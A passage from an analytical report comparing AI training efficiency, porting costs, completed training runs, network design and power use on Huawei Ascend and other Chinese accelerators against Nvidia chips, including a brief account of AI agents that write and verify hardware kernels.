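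Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports an MFU of 30.0% on a larger cluster of about 6,000 Ascend processors. Huawei's engineers fitted the model to the hardware by simulating candidate designs before training any of them. A companion paper, *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), reports a further 35% relative improvement from later software, on a smaller model that needed less communication. A well-tuned Ascend cluster can therefore probably reach an MFU of 30% to 35%. The Shenzhen baseline suggests that a developer who runs the public recipe without further tuning gets about a third of that, and would need nearly three times as many chips for the same work. That difference is larger than the 2.5-fold gap in FP8 compute per dollar between the 950DT and the B300 at Epoch AI's assumed prices.

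### MFU on Nvidia chips

Nvidia's figures are not always higher. The US company Reflection reportedly reached an MFU of only about 21% on B300s when training Beam, its first open model, released in November 2026. The next table converts these percentages into delivered speed per chip, without accounting for lost time. Beam appears twice because the result depends on whether the 21% is a share of the B300's BF16 peak or of its FP8 peak.

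| Model | Chip | MFU | Peak (PFLOPS) | Delivered (PFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, public recipe | 910C | 11.67% | 0.75 (BF16) | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, tuned | 910C | 34.22% | 0.75 (BF16) | 0.26 |
| Llama 3 405B | H100 | 38–43% | 0.99 (BF16) | 0.38–0.43 |
| Beam, if BF16 | B300 | about 21% | 2.5 (BF16) | 0.53 |
| Beam, if FP8 | B300 | about 21% | 5 (FP8) | 1.05 |

MFU also depends on the number format, the model's design, and how teams measure and report it, so this comparison does not show that Huawei's software is better than Nvidia's. The number format alone can halve or double an MFU figure. If a chip speeds up by half when it switches from BF16 to FP8, its MFU falls by a quarter because the peak has doubled. Llama 3 is dense, meaning it uses every parameter for every token, so its matrices are large and regular. Beam activates 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion parameters,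 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and spreads them over 256 experts, which leaves smaller matrices and more traffic between chips. Teams also count useful arithmetic differently, particularly in attention layers, and tend to publish the best configuration they found.

A fast chip is also harder to use fully. The B300 needs more operations per byte than the Ascends to reach its peak speed, so its MFU may be low simply because the model does too few operations per byte to use all of its computing capacity.

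With good engineering, Ascend and Nvidia chips reach fairly similar utilization, so most of the difference in delivered speed comes from Nvidia's higher peak compute rather than poor utilization on Ascend. Even at 21% utilization, a B300 does two to four times as much work as a tuned 910C.

### CANN and CUDA

Good engineering is harder to achieve on Ascend. Since 2007, developers have built a vast stock of kernels, libraries and debugging tools on CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips. Huawei's equivalent, CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks), includes a kernel library, a compiler and software for communication between chips. Most researchers write their models in PyTorch, a general framework, and an adapter translates each PyTorch operation into a CANN kernel. If no suitable kernel exists, the adapter may break the operation into many small steps, as in the Shenzhen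 profile, or the program may crash.

*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes an ordinary user's experience deploying two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a 16-chip Ascend system. Yu had to write twelve patches to Huawei's version of vLLM, a popular inference program, before both versions worked. Several faults appeared only when Yu combined features that Huawei's engineers had apparently not tested together. In one, the software never reserved memory for sparse attention when the model also accepted images, so the system started normally but crashed on the first real prompt. Yu also had to turn off several features that increase speed and set up a monitor to restart the service after hardware-level faults.

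One of the faults produced wrong answers without an error message. When Yu split the model between two groups of chips, the software merged data that should have stayed separate as it passed between them. Such errors are worse in training, where a slightly wrong calculation affects every later update and may not show up for weeks. Engineers who port a training run therefore have to compare it with a trusted one, kernel by kernel and then over long stretches of the loss curve (the record of the model's prediction error). Yu's study covers only inference on one machine. Training also needs a backward kernel for most operations, so more kernels can be missing or wrong.

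Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply* reports that DeepSeek faced unstable performance and slow links between chips when it tried to train on Ascend in 2025. DeepSeek has since become one of CANN's main contributors. On 30 September 2026, it released Ascend versions of the libraries it uses for matrix multiplication, attention and communication between experts. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, call Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028, or even 2027. That is hard to reconcile with Yu's twelve patches from July, though the two accounts describe different users. DeepSeek has its own kernel engineers and Huawei's close cooperation. An outside developer has neither, but can now copy much of DeepSeek's work if its model has a similar design.

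Estimates of porting costs vary with the model in the same way. In August 2026 the South China Morning Post reported one researcher's view that moving an established operation to Ascend adds at least 50% to a project's time and expense. *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026), which summarises the article, also gives an industry estimate that a difficult case takes about ten engineers more than half a year. For a widely used open model, a few developers might need several extra weeks.

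These numbers measure different things. Ten engineers for half a year is five engineer-years, or $1.5 million if each costs $300,000 a year. That is 50% of a $3 million project but only 0.5% of a $300 million one. If the 50% surcharge holds for large projects, most of it would have to come from delay and slow early training runs rather than salaries. Adding a separate penalty for low MFU could therefore count the same loss twice. The cost of porting falls mostly on the first project, because a developer who stays on Ascend can reuse the kernels. A developer who starts on Ascend has no old code to convert.

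### Kernels written by AI agents

AI agents now do some of this work. The Shenzhen team's agent, AuraKernel, starts from a working but slow kernel. A mathematical solver proposes how to divide the data among the chip's small internal memories, and a language model edits the code. The system keeps a new version only if it passes an accuracy test that the agent cannot alter and runs at least 2% faster on a real chip. AuraKernel produced the gains in sparse attention described above. In a single campaign, it also sped up 14 smaller kernels by an average factor of 2.06, including one by a factor of 11.9.

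In *ForgeTrain*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents the larger task of writing an entire training framework from an empty repository, for one model on one type of chip. The agent must first reproduce an established framework's results bit for bit. It may then change the order of calculations to gain speed, as long as the quality of training stays the same. The agent has no access to the scripts that evaluate its work, and a second agent checks for faked measurements. In all seven combinations of model and chip, on H100s and Ascend 910s, the new framework's MFU was higher than the established one's, by 4.7% to 33.2% in relative terms.

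This is good evidence that agents can take over part of the porting work, including the numerical checks, but weaker evidence about frontier training. The Ascend models in *ForgeTrain* had 130 million and one billion parameters, and models that small need little of the communication that took up half the time in the Shenzhen profile. *SLAI T-Rex* adds that language models have been trained on far less Ascend code than CUDA code, which makes porting harder for them.

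Agents also speed up training on Nvidia chips. If they raise MFU by 15% on both Nvidia and Ascend, an actor who switches needs fewer engineers, but the ratio between the chips stays the same. The ratio shrinks only if Ascend's MFU rises by a larger percentage, which is plausible for developers who start near 12% MFU but much less so for those already at 34%.

### Four Ascends for one Nvidia chip

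According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told prospective investors in July 2026 that the company had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Many readers took this to mean that, as a general rule, four Huawei accelerators equal one Blackwell chip.

For inference, Cunningham models a GB300 (a B300 sold together with Nvidia's own processor) as 2.9 to 3.3 times as fast as a 950DT. A rougher check compares a measured Nvidia result with Cunningham's forecast for Ascend. In a public benchmark, a rack of 72 GB300s processed about 79 billion tokens a day, or 1.1 billion per chip. Cunningham expects 16,000 Ascends to process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion a day, or 190 to 300 million per chip. By this measure the GB300 is about 3.7 to 5.7 times as fast, but the benchmark favoured Nvidia because it used shorter prompts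 and software tuned for Nvidia's chips. Cunningham's overall estimate is that the GB300 is three to five times as fast.

Cunningham estimates that matching one GB300 in frontier training takes eight to ten Ascends, assuming an MFU of 30%, taken from Huawei's Pangu result, and productive time of 40% to 75%. For example, Cunningham estimates that pre-training Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming that Moonshot used as much text as Meituan did for LongCat. This would take about 49 days on 50,000 950DTs and about five days on 50,000 GB300s, a ratio of 9.8.

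A training time of 49 days implies that each 950DT delivers 0.113 PFLOPS. That is 21% of its BF16 peak, which corresponds to 30% MFU and just under 70% productive time. A training time of five days implies 1.1 PFLOPS per GB300, which is 44% of its BF16 peak or 22% of its FP8 peak.

If the GB300s train in BF16, the estimate is generous to Nvidia. Reaching 44% overall would require Meta's best MFU and almost no lost time, and Cunningham does say that the GB300s could "theoretically" finish in five days. If they train in FP8, 22% is reasonable, but then both chips use about the same share of their peak, and the gap comes almost entirely from comparing Nvidia's FP8 with Huawei's BF16. That comparison is fair to the 910C but not to the 950DT, which supports FP8. If developers can train on the 950DT in FP8 and keep the same 21%, the run takes 27 days and the ratio drops to about 5.4. Nobody has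 shown this at scale, because the chip is only now reaching customers.

The ratio could also be much higher. Cunningham's full range for the Ascend run is 33 to 146 days, depending on utilization and lost time. With the Nvidia run fixed at five days, the ratio ranges from about 7 to 29. An estimate of eight to ten therefore assumes the Ascend cluster runs fairly well.

At Epoch AI's prices, a 950DT costs half as much as a B300, so a B300 speed advantage of eight to ten times per chip falls to four to five times per dollar, and an advantage of 5.4 times falls to 2.7. Both per-dollar figures apply to developers who reach 30% MFU. A developer who stayed at the Shenzhen team's starting point of 11.67% would pay about two and a half times as much for the same training.

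## Training runs completed on Chinese chips

Several developers have finished large pre-training runs on Chinese accelerators, but the efficiency of those runs is harder to establish because companies publish model sizes and chip counts more readily than running times, failures or costs. The table lists the main cases, with FLOP calculated as 6 × N × D where a token count is available.

| Model | Accelerators | Parameters (active) | Training data | FLOP |
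|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-2.0 (2026) | over 50,000, reportedly Ascend | 1.6 trillion (48 billion) | over 35 trillion tokens | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| TeleChat3-MoE, largest version (2025) | 8,192 Ascend | 1.1 trillion | – | – |
| Xing 4, 285B version (2026) | 8,192 Ascend 910C | 285 billion (17 billion) | – | – |
| Ling-Plus (2025) | five unnamed types | 290 billion (28.8 billion) | 9 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
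| JuZhou 1.0 (2026) | 224 Hygon K100 | 0.39 billion | 9 million images | – |

Ling-Plus is a partial exception, since its five types of accelerator probably included some of Nvidia's. It matters here for its cost figures.

### LongCat-2.0

The largest of these runs produced Meituan's LongCat-2.0, released on 30 June 2026. According to the model card, *LongCat-2.0*, Meituan carried out the full training run and deployment on "AI ASIC superpods" (an ASIC is a chip customised for particular work) and never had to return to an earlier checkpoint because the model's error had jumped. Pre-training used more than 50,000 domestic chips for over a month, according to 凤凰网科技's *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026). The model card doesn't rule out earlier experiments on Nvidia chips, and experiments can use more computing than the final run.

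Meituan has not named its supplier, but the evidence for Huawei is strong. Meituan credited Huawei's communication library, HCCL, with making training more stable, according to Shen (2026) in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*. Sources told 凤凰网科技 that the cluster was Ascend. The exact chip is less certain. The usual guess is the 910C, based on clues such as 64 GB of memory per die, according to xyzlabs in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*. Another clue is that Meituan used "supernodes" of up to 48 machines, according to *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's engineering notes by the browser company Tabbit. At eight chips per machine, the largest supernodes would have 384 chips, the same number as Huawei's CloudMatrix 384.

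It is also unclear what Meituan counts as a chip. Meituan reported less than 80 GB of memory per accelerator, which is consistent with one of a 910C's two 64 GB dies but not with the whole chip. The 50,000 "chips" may therefore be 25,000 910Cs, or 50,000 of the older 910B, which also has 64 GB.

LongCat's estimated training efficiency depends on whether its 50,000 devices are counted as whole 910Cs or single dies. LongCat reached a steady throughput of more than a trillion tokens a day, according to 杨 (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*. With 48 billion active parameters, a trillion tokens take about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, so each device delivered about 0.067 PFLOPS. That is 9% of a 910C's BF16 peak, or 18% of a single die's.

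Both figures are well below the MFU of over 30% that xyzlabs attributes to the run. At 30%, 50,000 whole 910Cs would have finished in about ten days, and 50,000 dies in about 20 days. Part of the remaining difference could come from lost time, attention arithmetic that the 6 × N × D formula leaves out, or periods when Meituan used only part of the cluster. Counting dies gives the more plausible result, though it is still slightly below the 21% of peak that Cunningham's estimate implies for a large Ascend run.

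Meituan claims a 70% cut in daily failures and a 1.5-fold gain in MFU for this run, but gives no baseline for either. Its claim to have trained China's first trillion-parameter model entirely on domestic hardware is doubtful, because China Telecom had described a 1.1-trillion-parameter model on Ascend the year before.

LongCat is a good model but was not the best available even at its release. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests whether a model can solve problems in real software projects, Meituan measured 59.5 for LongCat, 58.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 57.3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 54.2 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 0.9-point lead over GPT-5.5 is small for a test run by the model's own developer. Tabbit reports that LongCat trailed GPT-5.5 and the newer Claude Opus 4.8 in other tests on the model card, including web research, graduate-level science and following instructions. Developers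 cited by xyzlabs also placed it behind GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, in coding. These were the leading models of mid-2026, and better ones have been released since.

LongCat's usage before its launch provides some outside evidence of its quality. It ran anonymously as "Owl Alpha" on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among many companies' models, and became one of the three most used there. Tabbit describes Owl Alpha as free, so its popularity partly reflects the price, although xyzlabs treats the usage as paid demand and therefore a better test than a benchmark.

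Model quality is a poor measure of the cost penalty, because two clusters that perform the same training calculation accurately should produce equally good models, however long each takes. LongCat's scores suggest that numerical errors on the Chinese chips did not ruin the run, but they don't measure how much more the run cost than it would have on Nvidia hardware.

### China Telecom's models

China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, and Huawei have trained several generations of models on Ascend chips. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) describes models with 105 billion, 438 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters, trained with MindSpore, Huawei's alternative to PyTorch. The largest used 8,192 devices. The successor, Xing 4, followed in 2026. According to *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), its 285-billion-parameter version uses 8,192 Ascend 910C chips for pre-training, and a trillion-parameter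 version is in progress.

Both papers concentrate on engineering. Xing 4's active parameter count allows a rough estimate of its training compute. Training on an assumed 10 trillion tokens would require 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of LongCat's total. A cluster of this size, with 8,192 910Cs, could finish a run as large as LongCat's in about 105 days if each chip delivered 0.135 PFLOPS, which corresponds to 30% MFU and 60% productive time.

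Outsiders can examine only part of this work. China Telecom has released a version of Xing 4 that it trained entirely on Ascend, with 29 billion parameters, of which 4 billion are active per token. Its engineers have also published speed tests of the 285-billion-parameter version answering mathematics and coding questions, so a working model exists, but these tests do not measure the quality of its answers.

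The TeleChat3 work is more informative about what it takes to move a training run between chips. Before one training project on thousands of devices, the team found that the same model learned differently on two hardware platforms, even with identical weights, data and settings. The first prediction error matched, which ruled out a fault in the forward calculation, but the two systems diverged after the backward pass. The team compared intermediate values and traced the difference to how one framework applied weight decay, a routine step that shrinks parameters slightly during training.

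Liu and colleagues look for such faults by starting with a tiny model on one device, then adding devices, layers and ways of splitting the work until the discrepancy appears. They also check each operation against a reference calculation on an ordinary processor. This takes engineers' time and some chips, but finding a mistake after a month of training on 8,192 devices would be far more expensive.

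### DeepSeek's failed attempt

Lists of completed runs make Chinese chips look more dependable than they are, because developers seldom publish failures. The best-known failure is DeepSeek's R2, the planned successor to its R1 reasoning model. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R2 on Ascend but could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference. It has some of China's best training engineers, so other developers had little reason to expect better results with 2025 hardware and software.

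DeepSeek apparently split the work the same way for V4, which it released in April 2026. Shen reports that V4-Pro used domestic chips only for inference, and 凤凰网科技 cites media reports that training remained on Nvidia chips. These accounts leave open whether Ascend chips generated answers during reinforcement learning, since this counts as inference. *SLAI T-Rex* doesn't settle the question, because the Shenzhen team started with a model DeepSeek had already pre-trained.

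凤凰网科技 suggests that DeepSeek stayed with Nvidia because it was racing to match frontier models and already had efficient software for Nvidia chips. Meituan, a delivery company, cared more about a secure chip supply and had started working with domestic hardware in 2023. If so, DeepSeek's choice shows how much delay matters to a developer that can still get Nvidia chips, but not that DeepSeek would give up a model if Ascend were its only option.

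Huawei has also absorbed some of its customers' engineering costs. When the speech and language company iFlytek began training on Ascend in 2023, Huawei committed several hundred people, and at the peak more than a thousand engineers were working on the port at iFlytek's headquarters, according to the same article. iFlytek went on to train its Spark models on a 10,000-chip cluster. The port took far more work than the industry estimate of ten engineers for half a year for a difficult port, although later customers can reuse much of the resulting software. An actor without a close relationship with Huawei would have to pay for such help or manage without it.

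### Chips from other Chinese suppliers

There is less evidence of large-scale training on Chinese chips made by companies other than Huawei. Baidu is the main exception. It switched on a cluster of 34,000 Kunlunxin chips in April 2025 and has trained important versions of its Ernie models on Kunlunxin chips, including Ernie 5.1, according to 凤凰网科技. A large internet company that buys Cambricon chips told the publication that it uses them for inference, not for training large models. Moore Threads and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence trained RoboBrain 2.5, an eight-billion-parameter model for robots, on about a thousand Moore Threads S5000 GPUs.

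JuZhou 1.0 is an image generator small enough to run on a phone, so its training without Nvidia chips may establish little about training frontier models. Its developers used 224 Hygon K100 accelerators, each with 64 GB of memory and a 16-bit peak of 196 TFLOPS. The cluster's combined 16-bit peak equals that of about 44 H100s. The main network has only 0.385 billion parameters, so it didn't need to be split across chips in the elaborate ways that a trillion-parameter language model does.

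According to the *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026), the claim of independence from Nvidia covers only training and distillation, the step that teaches the model to produce an image in four passes instead of 28. An existing model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, generated the nine million training images, and the developers evaluated JuZhou on Nvidia V100s. It scored 0.70 on GenEval, which checks whether an image contains what the prompt asked for, against 0.55 for the larger SDXL. That is a respectable result for a small model, but it is almost no evidence of how frontier training would go on Hygon chips.

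### Ant Group's cost saving

One widely cited comparison seems to show that training can cost less on lower-specification hardware. Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company behind Alipay, trained Ling-Plus on five kinds of accelerator. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), by the company's Ling team, estimated that training on a trillion tokens cost 6.35 million yuan on the premium chip and 5.08 million on a lower-specification system, or 20% less.

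The team did not name the chips, but it published their specifications and an hourly "fair cost". The last two columns below add the cost per unit of peak compute and the chip with the most similar specifications.

| Device | Peak (TFLOPS) | Memory | Yuan per hour | Yuan per PFLOPS-hour | Resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 370 | 64 GB | 7 | 18.9 | Ascend 910B |
| B | 120 | 96 GB | 4.5 | 37.5 | unclear |
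| C | 312 | 80 GB | 10 | 32.1 | Nvidia A100 or A800 |
| D | 989 | 80 GB | 27.5 | 27.8 | Nvidia H100 or H800 |
| E | 147 | 96 GB | 5.64 | 38.4 | Nvidia H20 |

Of the four chips cheaper than the premium chip, D, only A costs less per unit of peak compute, and the other three cost more. "Lower-performance" chips are therefore not necessarily better value, and the saving probably depends on A.

If the lower-specification system consisted of A alone, training on a trillion tokens at the listed rates took about 726,000 device-hours on A and 231,000 on D. Each A delivered 0.066 PFLOPS, or 18% of its peak, and each D delivered 0.21 PFLOPS, or 21%. D was therefore about 3.1 times as fast but cost 3.9 times as much per hour. A's delivered speed is also very close to the 0.067 PFLOPS per device calculated for LongCat, which is consistent with Meituan counting dies or 910Bs.

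On this reading, the saving comes from the price of Nvidia chips in China, where export controls had made them scarce. The premium chip's price of 27.5 yuan an hour is about $3.80 at 7.2 yuan to the dollar. The saving would disappear if that price fell below 22 yuan, or about $3.05. If a buyer elsewhere could rent the same chip for $2 an hour, the lower-specification system would cost about 50% more than the premium one. Ant's result therefore applies to a Chinese developer paying scarcity prices, but not to a Gulf company that can buy from Nvidia openly.

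The estimate also appears to cover only computing. Over nine trillion tokens, the saving would come to 11.4 million yuan, or about $1.6 million, roughly the cost of ten engineers for half a year. Ant's engineers had to build tools to find faults, synchronise data between clusters and move jobs between different kinds of chip. They reported that tiny differences in precision between platforms could add up to noticeably different results. A company that trains many models can spread these engineering costs, but for a single run they could cancel the saving.

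The comparison is also dated, because device D belongs to the H100's generation. By Blablová and Rahman's figures, the B200 offers nearly three times as much 16-bit compute per dollar as the H100 did at its original price. Device A's price would have to fall by a similar proportion to preserve Ant's saving against a B200 bought at its normal price.

### Models built around weak hardware

Developers can also reduce the penalty by changing the model. The 910C's matrix unit is strong relative to its vector unit and memory, so China Telecom's engineers looked for model designs that do more of their computation as large matrix multiplications.

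Making a network wider and shallower can speed up training. Every layer adds operations that the matrix unit can't do, such as normalising values and choosing experts, and each layer has to wait for the one before it. For the 285-billion-parameter Xing 4, engineers cut the layers from 60 to 45 and widened each expert from 1,536 to 2,048 units. This kept the experts' total capacity roughly the same (60 × 1,536 = 45 × 2,048), but the chip performs fewer and larger multiplications. Training throughput rose by about 10%. TeleChat3-MoE had already used a similar layout.

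The engineers also changed how they divide the model among chips. A common method, pipeline parallelism, gives each group of chips a block of consecutive layers and passes small batches of data from one group to the next. The later groups have nothing to do until the first batch reaches them, and the earlier ones then wait for the backward pass, which starts at the last group, to come back to them. With p groups and m small batches,

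idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

so four groups and eight batches leave the chips idle for 3/11 of the time, or 27%.

For Xing 4, the team removed these stages. Each chip stores only a slice of the model's parameters. Just before a layer runs, the chips inside a SuperPoD, one of Huawei's large linked systems, assemble it over their fast connections, then free the memory afterwards. Only the combined updates have to cross the slower links between SuperPoDs. In a test on 1,024 chips, this shortened a training step from 36.4 seconds to 31.8. A better pipeline schedule had already reduced the time to 34.2 seconds, so the gain over that alternative was 7%.

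The optimizer, Muon, has to process each table of parameters whole, so the chips that shared a table had all been repeating the same calculation. Assigning each table to one chip cut the step time further, to 28.9 seconds.

Large training runs commonly combine five ways of splitting the work, and LongCat adds a sixth for a table of 135 billion parameters, in which the model looks up sequences of up to five tokens. A lookup takes almost no arithmetic, so the table adds capacity without adding many FLOP, but it takes up so much memory that Meituan had to spread it across many chips. According to xyzlabs, Meituan found that using the same 135 billion parameters for more experts brought almost no improvement. Some of LongCat's experts do no computation, so the model can use as few as 33 billion parameters on an easy token and as many as 56 billion on a hard one.

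Chips running a mixture-of-experts model normally have to wait while tokens travel to the experts. Another feature, a shortcut introduced in Meituan's earlier model LongCat-Flash, gives the chips other calculations to do in the meantime. According to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), Meituan trained LongCat-Flash on more than 20 trillion tokens in 30 days.

Sparse attention needed the most adaptation because it scatters memory reads, which slowed the 910C in the Shenzhen team's profile. Meituan developed a variant of DeepSeek's method that selects tokens in contiguous blocks where possible, so the chip can read them in sequence. The variant also reuses one selection across several layers, because neighbouring layers tend to pick the same tokens. Xing 4 shares selections in a similar way. In China Telecom's simulation of 32 910Cs reading long prompts, DeepSeek's sparse attention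 raised throughput to 2.67 times that of the original design, and sharing selections raised it to 4.68 times. The result applies to inference rather than training, and the engineers caution that real systems may gain less.

Many of these improvements would also help on Nvidia chips and so leave the cost ratio unchanged. Sparse attention came from DeepSeek, which reportedly still trains on Nvidia. Nvidia users can also skip unnecessary experts or remove duplicated optimizer work. Only changes that address a weakness specific to Ascend, such as its trouble with scattered memory reads, lower the ratio. The 10% gain in training speed from Xing 4's shallower layout would reduce a cost ratio of 2.5 only to about 2.3, even if Nvidia users gained nothing from the same design.

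## Power use and cluster size

Redesigning a model recovers only a little of the speed that Ascend chips lack. Huawei tries to recover more by joining more chips into each system. When Huawei unveiled its 2025 systems, Xu said it would build them with the process nodes "practically available to the Chinese mainland", which means using weaker chips than Nvidia does, and many more of them.

The unit of comparison is the scale-up domain, a group of chips joined by a system's fastest network so that they work almost as one machine. Nvidia's standard domain is a rack of 72 chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 of its 910Cs across 16 racks, four of which hold only switches. According to *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), each 910C is a third as fast as a Blackwell, but Huawei's system more than makes up for this by using five times as many chips. The system reaches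 300 PFLOPS in BF16, against about 180 for a rack of Nvidia's GB200 (the GB300's predecessor), and has 3.6 times the memory.

The table gives the speed at which each chip can send data into the network. Most of the figures come from Epoch AI.

| System | Chips | Link per chip (TB/s) | Network | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 (910C) | 384 | 0.4 | full speed | in use since 2025 |
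| Atlas 950, as announced | 8,192 | 1.0 | layered | no public example |
| Atlas 950, as sold | 1,024 | 0.84 | layered | early installations |
| Atlas 960E | 4,096 | – | – | due in 2027 |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 | full speed | in use |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 | full speed | due in late 2026 |

### Full-speed and layered networks

In Nvidia's rack, every chip connects directly to switches that forward data between chips. Each Blackwell can send 0.9 TB/s and receive the same amount, so the 72 chips together can send about 65 TB/s. The switches can carry all of it at once, so any chip can reach any other at full speed, however busy the rest of the rack is. Engineers call such a network non-blocking.

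A non-blocking network becomes expensive as the group grows, because a switch has a limited number of ports. Once the chips outnumber the ports, the network needs a second tier of switches to connect the first. Each first-tier switch must have as much capacity to the second tier as to its chips, so that every chip can communicate at full speed. The extra distance between racks also requires optical links, with transceivers that turn electrical signals into light and back.

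CloudMatrix 384's non-blocking network needs 6,912 transceivers, or 18 per chip. Nvidia announced a similar system with 256 H100 chips in 2022 but never produced it. Patel and colleagues say the transceivers and the second tier of switches made Nvidia's system too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

In systems with thousands of chips, Huawei connects only some pairs at full speed. In the Atlas 950 design, 64 chips share a cabinet, 16 cabinets form a group of 1,024 chips, and another layer of switches joins eight groups into a system of 8,192. Chips in the same cabinet have short, fast connections, but data sent to a distant chip travels over links shared by many other chips.

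In an invented example, each of the 64 chips in a cabinet can send 1 TB/s, but the links leaving the cabinet carry only 16 TB/s in total. A single chip sending data to another cabinet gets its full 1 TB/s. If all 64 send at once, each gets 0.25 TB/s, and the next network layer up may reduce that further.

Huawei doesn't publish the figures that would show how narrow the system's upper layers actually are, such as bisection bandwidth (the capacity between two halves of the system) and the speed between any two given chips. Its headline figure for the 1,024-chip version, 1.72 PB/s, is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each one's link in both directions (1,024 × 1.68 TB/s), so a system with very narrow upper layers would have the same total.

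Nvidia's network also slows down outside the rack, where data travels over a separate network at 0.1 TB/s per chip, a ninth of the speed inside. Even the 0.25 TB/s in the hypothetical case would be two and a half times as fast. An Atlas 950 may therefore be faster than Nvidia's network for a group of several hundred chips, although it can't match the rack's guaranteed speed for a group of 72.

How much the networking layers slow a training run depends on how engineers divide the work. Splitting a single matrix across chips creates very heavy traffic because the chips must combine partial results several times in each model layer, but each group of chips is small enough to stay inside a cabinet. Passing data between successive blocks of model layers needs much less bandwidth. Synchronising copies of the model moves a lot of data, but only once per training step, and the chips in a cabinet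 can add up their updates first and send out one combined set instead of 64.

Mixture-of-experts traffic is the hardest to keep local. Each token must be sent to its experts, which may be anywhere in the group, and the results must return before the next layer can start. If engineers spread the experts evenly over 16 cabinets and let tokens go to any of them, 15 out of 16 of these transfers leave the cabinet, and nearly all the chips make them at the same time. Engineers can restrict each token to experts in a few cabinets, but this limits which combinations of experts the model can use.

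Epoch AI thinks large pods could still suit models whose experts are spread across many chips. The messages between chips are often tiny, so performance depends more on how many messages a chip can handle than on its link bandwidth. This argument is stronger for inference than for pre-training, where bandwidth matters again because a chip can send each expert a large batch of tokens. In pre-training, the communication delays that the Shenzhen team measured on CloudMatrix could also grow on a layered system.

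### The Atlas 950 and its successor

The 8,192-chip Atlas 950 would fill about 160 cabinets and nearly 1,000 square metres, according to TechRadar's *Huawei debuts its Atlas 950 AI SuperPoD at MWC 2026* (2026). Its 8,000 PFLOPS in FP8 would equal about 22 racks of GB300s. The product Huawei now lists has either 64 or 1,024 chips.

The cabinet's chips are also weaker than the best 950DT. Dividing the cabinet's listed performance by 64 gives 0.49 PFLOPS per chip in BF16 and 0.92 in FP8, about 11% below the top version. In the specifications Lockwood compiles from Huawei's documents, these speeds match a variant with 32 matrix cores instead of 36. Each chip has 96 GB of memory instead of 144 GB, as Epoch AI expected for this year's production.

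This smaller Atlas 950 has reached some customers. In September, Huawei and China Telecom's Shanghai branch started a liquid-cooled 950DT cluster with room for 1,024 chips, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). Another cluster, in the southern port of Shantou, began processing foreign users' requests in November. Huawei also scheduled a cloud service on Ascend 950 clusters for 30 September in China and 30 November elsewhere, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). These are probably early installations, because Xu said in September that volume supply of the 950DT systems would begin around the end of the year.

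Even at 1,024 chips, the larger domain partly offsets the need for more chips. A 50,000-chip Ascend training cluster would consist of 49 domains of this size. At Cunningham's ratio of eight to ten Ascends per GB300, the equivalent Nvidia cluster would have 5,000 to 6,250 chips in 70 to 87 racks, each a single domain. The Ascend cluster would therefore have fewer domains to connect over slower links.

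Huawei has scaled back the next generation as well. It originally planned an Atlas 960 with 15,488 chips, but the Atlas 960E it announced in September 2026 has at most 4,096. The company hasn't explained the change. Larger domains are harder to assemble and contain more parts that can fail, and Nvidia had manufacturing trouble even with its 72-chip Blackwell rack. A two-tier network can connect 960E systems into a cluster of up to 512,000 chips, so a smaller domain doesn't limit the size of a training cluster.

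The 960E also uses a different kind of optical link, with optical engines placed beside the processors so that data travels a shorter distance as an electrical signal. According to Huawei (2026), 5,500 of these engines replace 48,000 conventional modules, save more than 550 kilowatts and double the time between faults. The power saving is about 134 watts per chip.

Huawei gives the 960E's availability as 99.8%. A run on 50,000 chips would need about 12 of these systems, and if the failure of any one stopped the run, it could proceed about 97.6% of the time (0.998¹²). Restarts and lost work would make productive time somewhat lower. But if the systems achieve the stated availability in use, this generation would remove much of the cost penalty from lost time.

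### Electricity per unit of training

Patel and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a CloudMatrix 384 system draws 4.1 times as much power as a GB200 rack. CloudMatrix also has about 1.7 times the peak compute, so it draws 2.5 times as much power per unit of BF16 compute.

The next table extends the comparison to the newer chips. It counts each chip's share of its system's switches and host processors where the figures include them. The 910C figure is based on Cunningham's estimate that 16,000 of these chips draw about 23 megawatts. Huawei lists about 100 kilowatts for an Atlas 950 cabinet with 64 chips, a figure that excludes any separate switch cabinets. Dividing the CloudMatrix figure by 4.1 gives 134 kilowatts for a GB200 rack. The figure of 150 kilowatts for a GB300 rack, whose chips run hotter, is an assumption.

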